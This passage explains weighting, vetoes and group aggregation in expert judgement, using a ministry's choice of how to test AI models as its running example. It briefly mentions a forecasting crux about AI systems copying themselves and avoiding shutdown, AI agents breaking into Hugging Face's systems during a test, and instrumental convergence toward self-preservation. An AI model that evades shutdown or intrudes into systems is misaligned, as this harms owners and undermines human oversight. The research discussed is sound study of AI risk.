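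Her other choices limit how large the weight can be. If she would still take embedded evaluators over the audit, 71 − 71c must be greater than 42 + 38c, so c has to be below about 0.27. This gives the analyst a range of 0.17 to 0.27. The analyst should then ask her for a number in the usual way, without mentioning the range. Suppose Expert 1 gives confidentiality 50 points, which makes its weight 0.2. The developer's own testing then scores 60, embedded evaluators 57 and the audit 50.

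This fits, but the analyst should be a little suspicious of how well it fits, because anyone can explain a single awkward choice by adding a criterion on which the chosen option happens to do best. The new criterion is justified only if it also predicts something besides that choice.

A good test is to change only confidentiality. Suppose the embedded evaluators had to work on company-owned devices, and the company screened everything they took out of the building for details an attacker could use. If that raised their confidentiality score from 0 to 80, their total would rise from 57 to 73, and Expert 1 should switch back to them. If her real concern was speed, she would stay with the developer's own testing despite the new rules.

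Making the embedded evaluators as fast as the employees would be a poorer test, because at a weight of 0.2 for confidentiality, the extra speed alone would also lift them to 73 points. Expert 1 should then switch whichever explanation is true. If she switches when only the secrecy rules change, the ministry has good evidence for the missing criterion and knows what it would have to offer to regain her support for embedded evaluators.

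## When criteria conflict in one expert's ranking

Even with a complete list of criteria, Expert 1's reasons favour different designs, so she needs a way to settle the conflict. If confidentiality is again left out, her weights of 0.5 for finding danger, 0.3 for independence and 0.2 for speed give embedded evaluators 71 points, the developer's own testing 50 and the outside audit 42.

### When one design is better all round

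Sometimes the criteria don't conflict. Suppose a firm offers a remote review that scores 50 on finding danger and 60 on independence, and takes 12 weeks. Embedded evaluators score 100 and 70 and also take 12 weeks. They dominate the remote review, so the ministry can prefer them without asking anyone to weight the criteria. An expert who cares only about finding danger and one who cares only about independence would both prefer them, as long as both accept the scores.

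People can easily overlook dominance in a table of numbers. In the toaster example, the family scored a £30 Kenwood even though it was worse than a £22 Philips on three criteria and better on none. The Department for Communities and Local Government points out that they could have eliminated the Kenwood before doing any calculations. It adds that dominance is rare in practice, probably because few people propose an option with no advantages.

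A dominated design may still beat other designs. The remote review would get 43 points from Expert 1 (0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 60), one more than the outside audit. If the developer might refuse to let embedded evaluators in, the ministry should keep the remote review as a fallback. If an expert still prefers the remote review to embedded evaluators, she must be disputing a score or using a criterion that isn't on the list.

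### The weight at which the order flips

The criteria conflict in the ministry's three original designs. Expert 1 gives up speed to get embedded evaluators, so the analyst might ask how much more important speed would have to be for her to change her mind.

Call the weight of speed s. The other two weights share the remainder, 1 − s. If they stay in the ratio 5 to 3, finding danger gets 5/8 of it and independence 3/8. The totals are then:

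- Developer's own testing: (5/8 × 60 + 3/8 × 0) × (1 − s) + 100 × s = 37.5 + 62.5s
- Outside audit: (5/8 × 0 + 3/8 × 100) × (1 − s) + 60 × s = 37.5 + 22.5s
- Embedded outside evaluators: (5/8 × 100 + 3/8 × 70) × (1 − s) + 0 × s = 88.75 − 88.75s

The developer's own testing ties with embedded evaluators when 37.5 + 62.5s = 88.75 − 88.75s, so s = 51.25/151.25, or about 0.34. This is the *flip point* for speed, above which the developer's own testing ranks first.

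The ministry learns more from the flip point than from the ranking alone. Suppose a colleague of Expert 1 gives speed a weight of 0.33 and keeps the other two weights in the same ratio. Her ranking is identical, but embedded evaluators lead by only about 1 point, so a slight change in her weight on speed would put the developer's own testing first, while Expert 1's weight would have to change much more.

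The flip point also corresponds to 82 swing-weighting points for speed, about twice the 40 that Expert 1 gave. The analyst can therefore ask whether saving ten weeks could be worth four-fifths as much as the whole improvement in finding danger, which is easier to answer than whether 40 is exactly right. If Expert 1 answers "nowhere near", embedded evaluators keep first place.

The other weights have flip points too. In each row below, the two weights not named stay in their original ratio.

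| Criterion | Expert 1's weight | Embedded evaluators lose first place | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding danger | 0.5 | below 0.30 | Outside audit |
| Independence | 0.3 | above 0.64 | Outside audit |
| Speed | 0.2 | above 0.34 | Developer's own testing |

The weight on speed is the closest to its flip point, so if Expert 1 has time for only one more question about weights, it should be about speed. That flip point, 0.34, depends slightly on which other weights are reduced to give speed more. It would be 0.32 if all the extra weight came from independence and 0.35 if it all came from finding danger.

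An analyst can test scores in the same way. Suppose new evidence showed that the company's testers find as much danger as embedded evaluators do. Their score on finding danger would rise from 60 to 100 and their total from 50 to 70, still 1 point below Expert 1's first choice. Her first choice therefore doesn't depend on her low opinion of the testers' skill, although her confidence in that choice might.

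Raising a criterion's weight doesn't always help the option someone has in mind. Fred, the father in the toaster example, thought more weight on even toasting would favour the Philips he had first bought. His daughter doubled the weight, but the leading toaster had the same top rating for evenness as the Philips, so its total rose too.

The Department says that rankings often change very little when the weights change, partly because options that do well on one criterion tend to do well on others. That may not hold for the ministry's designs, since each is best on one criterion and worst on another.

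### What a veto does to the ranking

Under the additive rule, enough speed can always make up for a lack of independence. If Expert 1 instead rejected any design that scores below 50 on independence, the developer's own testing would drop out, embedded evaluators would still lead, and the audit would move up to second. If she ruled out the slowest design instead, embedded evaluators would drop out and the developer's own testing would lead the audit by 50 to 42. If she applied both vetoes, only the audit would remain, although it comes last under her weights and is the worst at finding danger.

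The analyst should restate each veto as a condition that can be checked for each design on its own, such as "a first result within eight weeks" or "the testers can publish without the company's permission." A rule like "not the slowest" depends on which designs are on the list, because once embedded evaluators are eliminated, the audit becomes the slowest. A minimum score has the same problem, since a 50 on independence only means halfway between the worst and the best of these three designs. The Government Analysis Function suggests using absolute minimums to eliminate options before the analysis, but warns against narrowing the acceptable range unnecessarily.

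Minimums can also favor a balanced design that the additive rule would never rank first. For example, a joint team of employees and outsiders that scored 50 on every criterion would total 50 under any weights. The other three designs average at least 53 on each criterion, so at least one of them would beat the joint team whatever the weights. An expert who wants a design with no serious weakness might still reasonably prefer the joint team. If she required at least 40 on every criterion, it would be the only design left.

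### Telling a veto from a large weight

People sometimes say "I would never accept that" when they mean they would be hard to persuade. An expert with a veto on independence would choose the audit over the developer's own testing. So would an expert with no veto who gives independence a weight above about 0.35 and weights the other two criteria in the same ratio as Expert 1.

The analyst can separate them by making the rejected design more and more attractive. If the company's testers found everything that embedded evaluators would find, only an expert with a weight above 0.45 on independence would still choose the audit. If the audit also took 12 weeks instead of 6, that threshold would rise to 0.5. Most people who merely care a great deal about independence will switch at some point.

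An expert who still refuses has either a veto or a very large weight, and the analyst can try smaller steps to tell which. If the expert gives independence a weight of 0.6, a ten-point gain in independence adds 6 points to the total anywhere on the scale. If the expert requires a minimum of 50, moving from 45 to 55 makes a design acceptable, while moving from 75 to 85 may hardly matter.

Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade off *protected values*. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca propose that these values express absolute rules about actions rather than judgements of their consequences. Lim and Baron examined 20 such values in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. In all three countries, people with protected values tended to be insensitive to the size of a violation, to feel a moral obligation and to be angry when someone broke the rule. Strength of feeling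 alone didn't seem to explain these tendencies. An analyst could therefore ask Expert 1 whether one tester on the company's payroll would be as bad as ten. If she says yes, she is probably following a rule rather than applying a large weight.

### Do stated vetoes survive a concrete trade-off?

People may maintain a veto no matter how good a bargain they are offered. For *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. The students said whether each action would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or never. On average, 57% of the answers were "never".

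The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would make those actions acceptable. They found a counterexample for 53% of their "never" answers but changed only 10% of them. In later experiments, people expressed fewer absolute values when the harm was smaller or less likely.

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are unstable and open to challenge. The later experiments support this better than the interviews, where nine out of ten "never" answers survived. The wording of a question may also matter. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making*, people with protected values paid more attention to quantities when researchers pointed them to the net benefits.

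Keeping a rule can be sensible even when you know of an exception. Baron and Leshner mention an argument from utilitarian philosophers, who judge actions by their consequences, that some exceptions are so hard to recognise that people do better never to make them. Expert 1 might grant that some company could be trusted to test its own models, yet doubt that a ministry could tell which one. Her veto would then rest on a reason that the ministry can examine. If she can't think of a reason and would accept a design that just misses her minimum, the analyst should ask her for a weight instead.

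### Adding against multiplying

Another way to combine criteria is to multiply them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, used this rule to rank areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The list contained 105 areas, and the survey encouraged people to rate only those they knew well. For each area, they said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

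- *Importance*: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get what they call its "promise". The table shows the five leading areas and two others, along with the sum of each area's two ratings for comparison.

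| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 9.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 9.00 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 9.00 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 8.89 |
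| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 8.75 |
| Understanding how language models reason (12th) | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 8.50 |
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces (44th) | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 7.50 |

Multiplying the ratings penalises an imbalance between them. If one area is rated 5 and 2 and another 3 and 4, adding gives both a score of 7, but multiplying gives the first 10 and the second 12. O'Brien and colleagues multiply because they think an area has to do well on both criteria to deserve priority. That is reasonable for funding decisions, since money that achieves nothing is wasted however important the problem is.

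At the top of this list, the choice between the two rules hardly matters, because the leading areas have high ratings on both criteria. Adding the ratings keeps the first eight areas in the same order apart from two ties, and moves research on how models reason from twelfth to joint ninth. Ignoring tractability changes the ranking much more, moving access control from 44th to joint third.

The small number of raters casts more doubt on the ranking than the choice between adding and multiplying does. Only three people rated the importance of forecasting new abilities. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have dropped from first to third. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas because they had too few ratings, including auditing mechanisms and everything under fairness, ethics and privacy. An area's absence from the ranking therefore doesn't mean experts considered it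 unimportant.

O'Brien and colleagues also say that the 15 most promising areas in their survey all average at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two of the 15 average only 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. If they had enforced these minimums, work on transparency and communication protocols and on pluralistic value alignment would have replaced those two. One of them, research on how models reason, would have been dropped despite a perfect rating for importance.

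The tractability ratings depend on the budget in the question. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that access control and similar security work probably needs larger programmes lasting several years, so a government with $1 billion could reasonably use a different ranking. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which summarises a paper informed by more than 20 experts, gives separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective priorities are foundations such as shared resources and assessment protocols, while the most important tend to require large institutions or governments. Separate lists show this conflict, which a single combined score would hide.

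### Why multiplication needs a meaningful zero

Multiplying ratings only makes sense if zero means none of the thing being rated. O'Brien and colleagues number their five answers from 1 to 5, but they could just as well have used 0 to 4. On their scale, an area rated 5 and 2 beats one rated 3 and 3 by 10 to 9. If the same answers were numbered from 0, the ratings would be 4 and 1 against 2 and 2, and the areas would tie at 4. Adding the ratings puts the first area ahead by 1 point on either scale.

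The problem is starker in the ministry's example, where each of the three designs scores 0 on one criterion, so multiplying the scores would give all three a total of 0. That would be absurd, because a 0 only marks the worst design in the set on that criterion, and a result after 12 weeks is still worth having.

Multiplication does suit some quantities, such as the share of faults that testers find and the share of their findings that they report. If the company's testers find nine out of ten planted faults but report only half of those, the ministry hears about 4.5 faults on average. It would hear about six from auditors who find six and report them all. If either share is zero, the ministry hears about no faults, so a product of zero is correct.

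This is also why some experts can't put a value on independence until they know how much the testers will find. The Department for Communities and Local Government compares such cases to ordering in a restaurant, where most people choose a main dish without looking at the wine list but may choose a wine to suit the dish. It suggests merging the two criteria into one or setting a minimum before trying complicated formulas. In the ministry's case, the merged criterion could be the share of faults it hears about. Any remaining value of independence, such as public trust, would need a separate criterion.

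### Why the best package isn't a list of the best measures

Adding can also fail when an expert chooses several measures at once. Suppose the ministry can fund two measures, and a developer's models have 100 serious faults a year. On their own, audits would get 50 of them fixed, access for outside researchers 45 and incident reporting 30. Audits and researcher access are the best two individually, but if 40 of the faults they catch are the same, together they would get only 55 fixed. Audits and incident reporting would get 80 fixed if they had no overlap.

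Other measures fix more faults together than the sum of what each fixes alone. Deep access for testers might fix only 10 faults if the company can suppress the findings, and a right to publish might fix only 10 if the testers see too little to publish. Together they might fix 90. An expert who builds her package by adding whichever measure helps most at each step would take audits and then incident reporting. She would miss the better pair because neither measure in it fixes many faults alone.

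Nobody can rate every possible package. When researchers asked 76 experts to choose the best ten of 27 measures, there were more than 8 million possible answers. An analyst can still learn a good deal by asking an expert for her preferred package and how much worse it would be without each measure in turn. The analyst should also ask which measures only work in combination.

A dispute over nuclear waste shows how much can depend on whether options are judged singly or as packages. According to the Department, analysts ranked five possible disposal sites in the United States, and the government then chose the first, third and fifth to investigate further. Skipping a high-ranking site can make sense, since investigating two very similar sites at once is poor value. Ralph Keeney, who conducted the Seagate interviews, therefore analyzed combinations of three sites. He found that investigating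 sites one after another would be more cost-efficient, and his analysis still excluded the fifth site. The government's choice led to a congressional investigation and 46 lawsuits.

AI research funders could make the mistake of funding only the top-ranked areas in a survey. Six of the ten leading areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The experts rated each area separately, so their answers don't show whether a tenth project would add much to the other nine.

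### Are some criteria impossible to trade?

Some people object to setting an exchange rate between certain values. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Baron and Leshner quote, criticises cost-benefit analysis for ignoring the possibility that people value endangered species as "unique and irreplaceable higher goods". In her view, the distinction between higher and lower goods supports norms against trading one for the other. An expert might similarly say that no number of weeks saved could compensate the public for losing an independent check on a dangerous technology.

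If the expert means that independence always comes first, she can still rank the designs by comparing them on independence and using the other criteria only to break ties. A more radical claim is that two designs can be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

The usual argument for incomparability relies on a small improvement. Suppose an expert can't say whether the audit or embedded evaluators are better. If the two were exactly equal, making the audit one day faster would be enough for her to prefer it. If she still can't choose, they weren't equal. No pair of totals can represent her view, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

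The expert may hesitate because their weights are imprecise. At Expert 1's weight for speed, a week is worth 2 points and a day about 0.3, and hardly anyone can judge designs that finely. The analyst can check by offering a bigger improvement, such as cutting the audit from 6 weeks to 2, which is worth 8 points. If the expert then chooses the improved design, imprecision is enough to explain the hesitation. If the expert still can't choose after several large improvements, incomparability becomes more plausible.

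Difficulty alone is weak evidence that two things can't be compared. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* cites evidence that people often make consistent and reliable judgements even when they find a comparison hard. It suggests that people with protected values are usually unwilling, rather than unable, to make trade-offs. Baron and Leshner add that nobody can devote all their resources to one value, so governments have to make trade-offs. They are right, but when a ministry picks a design because it has to choose, its choice doesn't prove that the design was better.

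The analyst doesn't have to make an expert choose between the audit and embedded evaluators. She can record that the expert prefers both to the developer's own testing but doesn't rank them against each other. She can also look for a change that would reduce the conflict. If embedded evaluators could deliver a first usable report after 4 weeks instead of 12, their speed score would rise from 0 to 80 on the original scale. Expert 1's total for them would rise from 71 to 87, and she would give up much less speed to get the design she prefers.

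## When experts disagree about the reasons

Expert 1 has settled her own conflict, but a ministry rarely asks only one person. Expert 2 accepts the same scores but weights finding danger at 0.1, independence at 0.6 and speed at 0.3. His totals are 78 for the outside audit, 52 for embedded evaluators and 36 for the developer's own testing. He therefore ranks the outside audit first, while Expert 1 ranks it last. How the ministry should respond depends on what they disagree about.

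### Facts, weights and meanings

Experts 1 and 2 disagree only about weights, so proving every score correct wouldn't resolve their disagreement. The analyst can check whether both had the same ranges in mind and ask each to respond to the other's reasons. If they still disagree, someone has to choose between their values, and a minister who answers to the public has a better claim to do that than an analyst.

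Another panel member gives the criteria the same weights as Expert 1 but votes for the audit, as Expert 2 does. She thinks auditors who have attacked many companies' systems know tricks that insiders don't, so on the original scale she gives the audit 80 for finding danger instead of 0. This raises the audit's total from 42 to 82, above the 71 for embedded evaluators. Unlike Expert 2, she disagrees with Expert 1 about facts, which the ministry could check by hiding faults in a test system and counting how many each team finds.

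Another expert votes for the audit because he takes "outside audit" to mean auditors with building passes and accounts on the company's network. That is close to having embedded evaluators. The analyst should rewrite the description and ask him again, since he and the others are not yet judging the same design.

If two experts differ in both scores and weights, the analyst can swap the scores and the weights separately. If the experts' rankings match when both use the same weights, but not when both use the same scores, they should discuss values, and the ministry doesn't need to pay for planted faults.

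All of these disagreements appeared in the Delphi study of 272 experts. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about who is vulnerable to each risk as largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle settle it. They call disagreement about responsibility largely normative. For example, whether suppliers of data and computing power should be held responsible for harm from interacting AI systems depends on how much blame one assigns to remote causes. When asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. The scale of harm covered only people and institutions, so the researchers left those ratings out of their main figures.

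Some factual disputes will still be unresolved when the ministry makes its decision. The experts in the same study disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks such as misaligned AI that have no historical record. In such cases, the ministry can at least ask each expert what evidence over the next year would change her estimate.

### Agreement for opposed reasons

It is worth asking the same questions when experts agree. Suppose a former regulator and an engineer on the panel both rank embedded evaluators first. The former regulator likes them because they need 12 weeks, during which the company can't release its model. The engineer likes them because evaluators who stay on only have to learn the company's systems once, so each new model doesn't need a fresh audit.

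The ministry then learns that evaluators who have already tested one model can test the next in three weeks. The engineer is delighted, but the former regulator no longer has her original reason and may now prefer the audit, which takes six weeks every time. Both accept the new fact, and neither has changed priorities. They react differently because they wanted opposite things from the start.

Averaging the experts' scores would have hidden this disagreement. The engineer scores speed as the ministry does, giving 100 to the developer's own testing, 60 to the audit and 0 to embedded evaluators. The former regulator, who values delay, would reverse the scale and give them 0, 40 and 100. Every design averages 50, so an analyst who saw only the averages might conclude that speed doesn't matter to this panel.

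Something similar may well happen among real experts. In the 2024 survey of 76 experts, some chose measures that companies could easily carry out, while others chose whatever would slow the arrival of powerful AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compare 3,555 papers from two research communities that often quarrel. AI ethics researchers have concentrated on injustice and on harms that people already suffer, while AI safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate risks from future capabilities. Both communities worry about weak governance and a lack of transparency. A researcher from each could therefore support the same disclosure law but disagree when the ministry decides whether companies must disclose error rates by ethnic group or the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

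That split is a conjecture, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied papers, not votes. But they warn that groups can share conferences and committees while talking past one another, which produces "an appearance of unity without substantive integration". They used a language model to classify the papers, and 95.4% fell under "disengagement" from the tensions between the fields. Only 59 papers fell under "critical bridging", which means facing the differences while looking for common problems. The two researchers define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which seems too strong for many of these papers. Someone writing about a narrow technical problem may have had no reason to mention the other field.

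An agreement can still have value when the reasons behind it are opposed. The former regulator and the engineer can sign the same recommendation today, and the ministry can act on it. But the ministry should ask each of them what would make them drop the design. If one says "if it got faster" and the other says "if it got slower", the ministry knows to monitor the design's speed.

### The IDEA protocol

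After collecting the reasons, the analyst can share them with the panel. The European Policy Delphi did this only in part, but Saeri and colleagues went further. After each of the first two rounds, they showed the experts charts of everyone's ratings, the anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, then invited revisions. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers pre-filled the later forms with each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made keeping an answer the easiest choice.

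The *IDEA protocol* is a modified Delphi method with a set order for exchanging reasons. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it to estimate how much AI could help people who carry out attacks:

1. *Investigate*: each expert studies the material and makes a first estimate alone.
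2. *Discuss*: the experts look at one another's estimates and reasons and talk about the differences.
3. *Estimate*: each expert makes a second estimate, again alone.
4. *Aggregate*: the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

For every quantity, an expert gives four answers: her best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and her confidence that the truth lies between those two values. For example, Expert 1 might estimate that embedded evaluators would find eight of ten planted faults, with a low of five, a high of nine and 80% confidence. The protocol lets experts set their own ranges, which is supposed to reduce overconfidence. Murray and colleagues also bring in superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to question the experts' reasoning during the discussion.

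The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people think critically, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues have a computer pick one expert at random, draw values from that expert's ranges for every part of the calculation, work out the total risk, and repeat the process many times. Each run therefore avoids mixing an optimist's answers with a pessimist's. If the panel has two camps, the results can show two clusters, which a single average would hide.

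*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the protocol to a ransomware attack against smaller companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The full exercise called for 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers left out steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time. The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1. Publishing such numbers does help experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", as Murray and colleagues argue, but two experts who both write 30% may still have different reasons.

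This takes up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. The protocol also suits scores better than weights, because pooling estimates can bring the ministry closer to a true value only if there is one.

### Do exchanged reasons improve judgements or only align them?

If experts agree more after a discussion, they may have learned something or just given in. Researchers can tell which happened only when they know the right answer.

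Structured exchange has a fairly good record on questions of that kind. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method around 2000 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two, and tied in two. In one of their own experiments, people who received others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only the group's median, but their changes tended to be improvements.

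Showing people each other's estimates without the reasons can do harm. In 2011 Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and let some of them see the others' estimates between rounds. The estimates converged, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported a better result from a crowd of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires, who answered general knowledge questions alone and then discussed some of them in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The participants in Buenos Aires could argue as well as compare numbers, and the researchers averaged answers from groups that had not influenced one another.

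Nobody yet knows the right answers to most questions about AI risk. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), cybersecurity experts split into two groups and considered five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, they estimated a criminal group's chance of creating malware with help from an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. They were told that the chance without AI was 25%. They had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

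On the easiest puzzle, one expert began at 75% and dropped to 30% after the discussion, while everyone else finished between 25.5% and 29%. On the hardest puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group finished at 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in the other group both finished at 38%. Both groups had read the same material. The first group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. The second reasoned that real malware development is messier than the puzzles.

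One member of the second group wrote that the discussion had led them to give more weight to whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less to "is this a hard task". Yet this expert's estimate barely moved, from 37% to 38%. The groups may have differed from the beginning, and five people are too few to show that discussion caused the difference. Still, a ministry that had convened only one of the groups would have seen a reassuring consensus. The five final answers average about 58%, which is not close to what anyone in either group believed.

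The pilot also shows how easily experts can seem to disagree when they have only understood a question differently. The experts asked how well defended the company was and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Murray and colleagues learned in later conversations that two people had misread the question, and had to discard their answers.

At least some experts resist bad reasons. While one cybersecurity specialist was checking twelve probabilities for the later risk models, the researchers secretly falsified three and supplied false explanations for them. He objected to all three. That is encouraging after the choice blindness experiments, but he was only one person, reviewing other people's figures without a panel that might have swayed him.

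### Eight weeks of argument, and five minutes of reading

Saeri and colleagues suggest that *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, may resolve disputes that a Delphi study can only expose. The best-known adversarial collaboration on AI risk gives little support to this suggestion.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to read, debate and make forecasts for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, reports the results. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments in the project weren't what had changed their views.

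The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap. The two sides were much closer when asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with the median sceptic saying 30% and the median worried participant 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go wrong, which the original figures of 0.1% and 25% could not have shown.

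The project's journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". Since then, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. This bears on the crux about autonomy but doesn't resolve it, because breaking into a company's systems doesn't show that agents could survive attempts to shut them down. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with the same participants, so it is unclear how far recent events have narrowed the disagreement that remained after eight weeks of argument.

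Short arguments may change experts' views even less than long ones. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academic researchers. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short text. A computer assigned each person either one of three warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article.

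Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. Readers also had no one to answer their objections. One complained that the argument relied on naive extrapolation from a graph, and an opponent in the same room could at least have tried to respond.

Field suggests that experts may be sceptical more because they are unfamiliar with safety research than because they disagree with it. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation, were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation is weak (−0.23), and it could arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, reading an argument should also make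 more difference than it did, though five minutes of reading is a poor test.

The survey contains an example of shallow agreement. Before reading anything, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, but a headline that reported only the 77% would make people who hold both seem alarmed.

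### Three rankings without a winner

The ministry may still have to combine differing views after the discussion. Expert 3 accepts the same scores as the others but gives a weight of 0.3 to finding danger, 0.1 to independence and 0.6 to speed. The table shows each expert's totals.

| | Developer's own testing | Outside audit | Embedded outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50 | 42 | 71 |
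| Expert 2 | 36 | 78 | 52 |
| Expert 3 | 78 | 46 | 37 |
| Average | 54.7 | 55.3 | 53.3 |

Taking the designs two at a time and letting the majority decide produces no overall winner here, even though each expert's own ranking is consistent. Experts 1 and 2 prefer embedded evaluators to the developer's own testing, experts 1 and 3 prefer the developer's own testing to the audit, and experts 2 and 3 prefer the audit to embedded evaluators. Every design therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, called a *majority cycle*, in 1785.

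A chairman could exploit the cycle. If he has the panel vote on two designs and then vote between the winner and the third, whichever design he holds back will win. Counting first, second and third places produces a tie, because each design has one of each.

Averaging does produce an order, with the audit first, but the order is fragile. If the audit took seven weeks instead of six, its speed score would fall from 60 to 50 and its average to 51.7. It would drop from first place to last, even though no expert's ranking had changed.

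Averaging the totals also assumes that a point means the same to every expert. Expert 2's totals are spread over 42 points and Expert 1's over 29, so Expert 2 has more influence on the result. An analyst who thought this unfair could rescale the totals so that each expert's favourite gets 100 and least favourite gets 0. The averages would then be 46.0 for embedded evaluators, 42.5 for the developer's own testing and 40.7 for the audit, the reverse of the order before rescaling. Both methods are defensible, and we can't tell from the experts' answers which is right.

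The statement "Our experts rank the outside audit first" would reflect the ministry's rule for combining rankings as much as the experts' preferences. Two of the three experts would rather have the developer test its own model than hire the auditors. Readers need to know which rule produced the ranking, how large the lead is, and whether a majority prefers the winner to each rival. A better rule won't remove the difficulty, because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method based only on individual rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent group ranking while meeting a few mild conditions, including that the group's order of two options shouldn't depend on how people rank a third.

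### When majorities accept the reasons but reject the conclusion

The panel could try to avoid this problem by voting on reasons instead of options. Suppose the ministry asks the same three experts whether developers should need a licence. They all agree that licensing is justified if and only if the risk is severe and the regulator is competent.

| | Is the risk severe? | Is the regulator competent? | Should developers need a licence? |
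|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel votes two to one that the risk is severe, two to one that the regulator is competent, and two to one against the licence that would follow from those judgements. Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this *discursive dilemma* in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), building on a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. They proved that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats everyone equally, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

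The panel therefore has to give something up. If it decides by premises, it votes on severity and competence and accepts the conclusion that follows, here a licence. The ministry can then publish a decision with reasons that support it, and apply the same findings to the next case. Deciding by premises also makes good use of specialists, because experts on risk can settle severity and experts on regulators can settle competence.

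If the panel decides by conclusions, it votes only on the licence and rejects it. This respects what the experts recommend, and it spares the ministry from imposing a licence in the name of a panel that mostly opposes it. It also removes Expert 2's incentive to pretend to think that the risk isn't severe, which could block the licence under the other procedure. An expert's vote on the conclusion can also reflect reasons that the two premises leave out, such as the burden on small companies.

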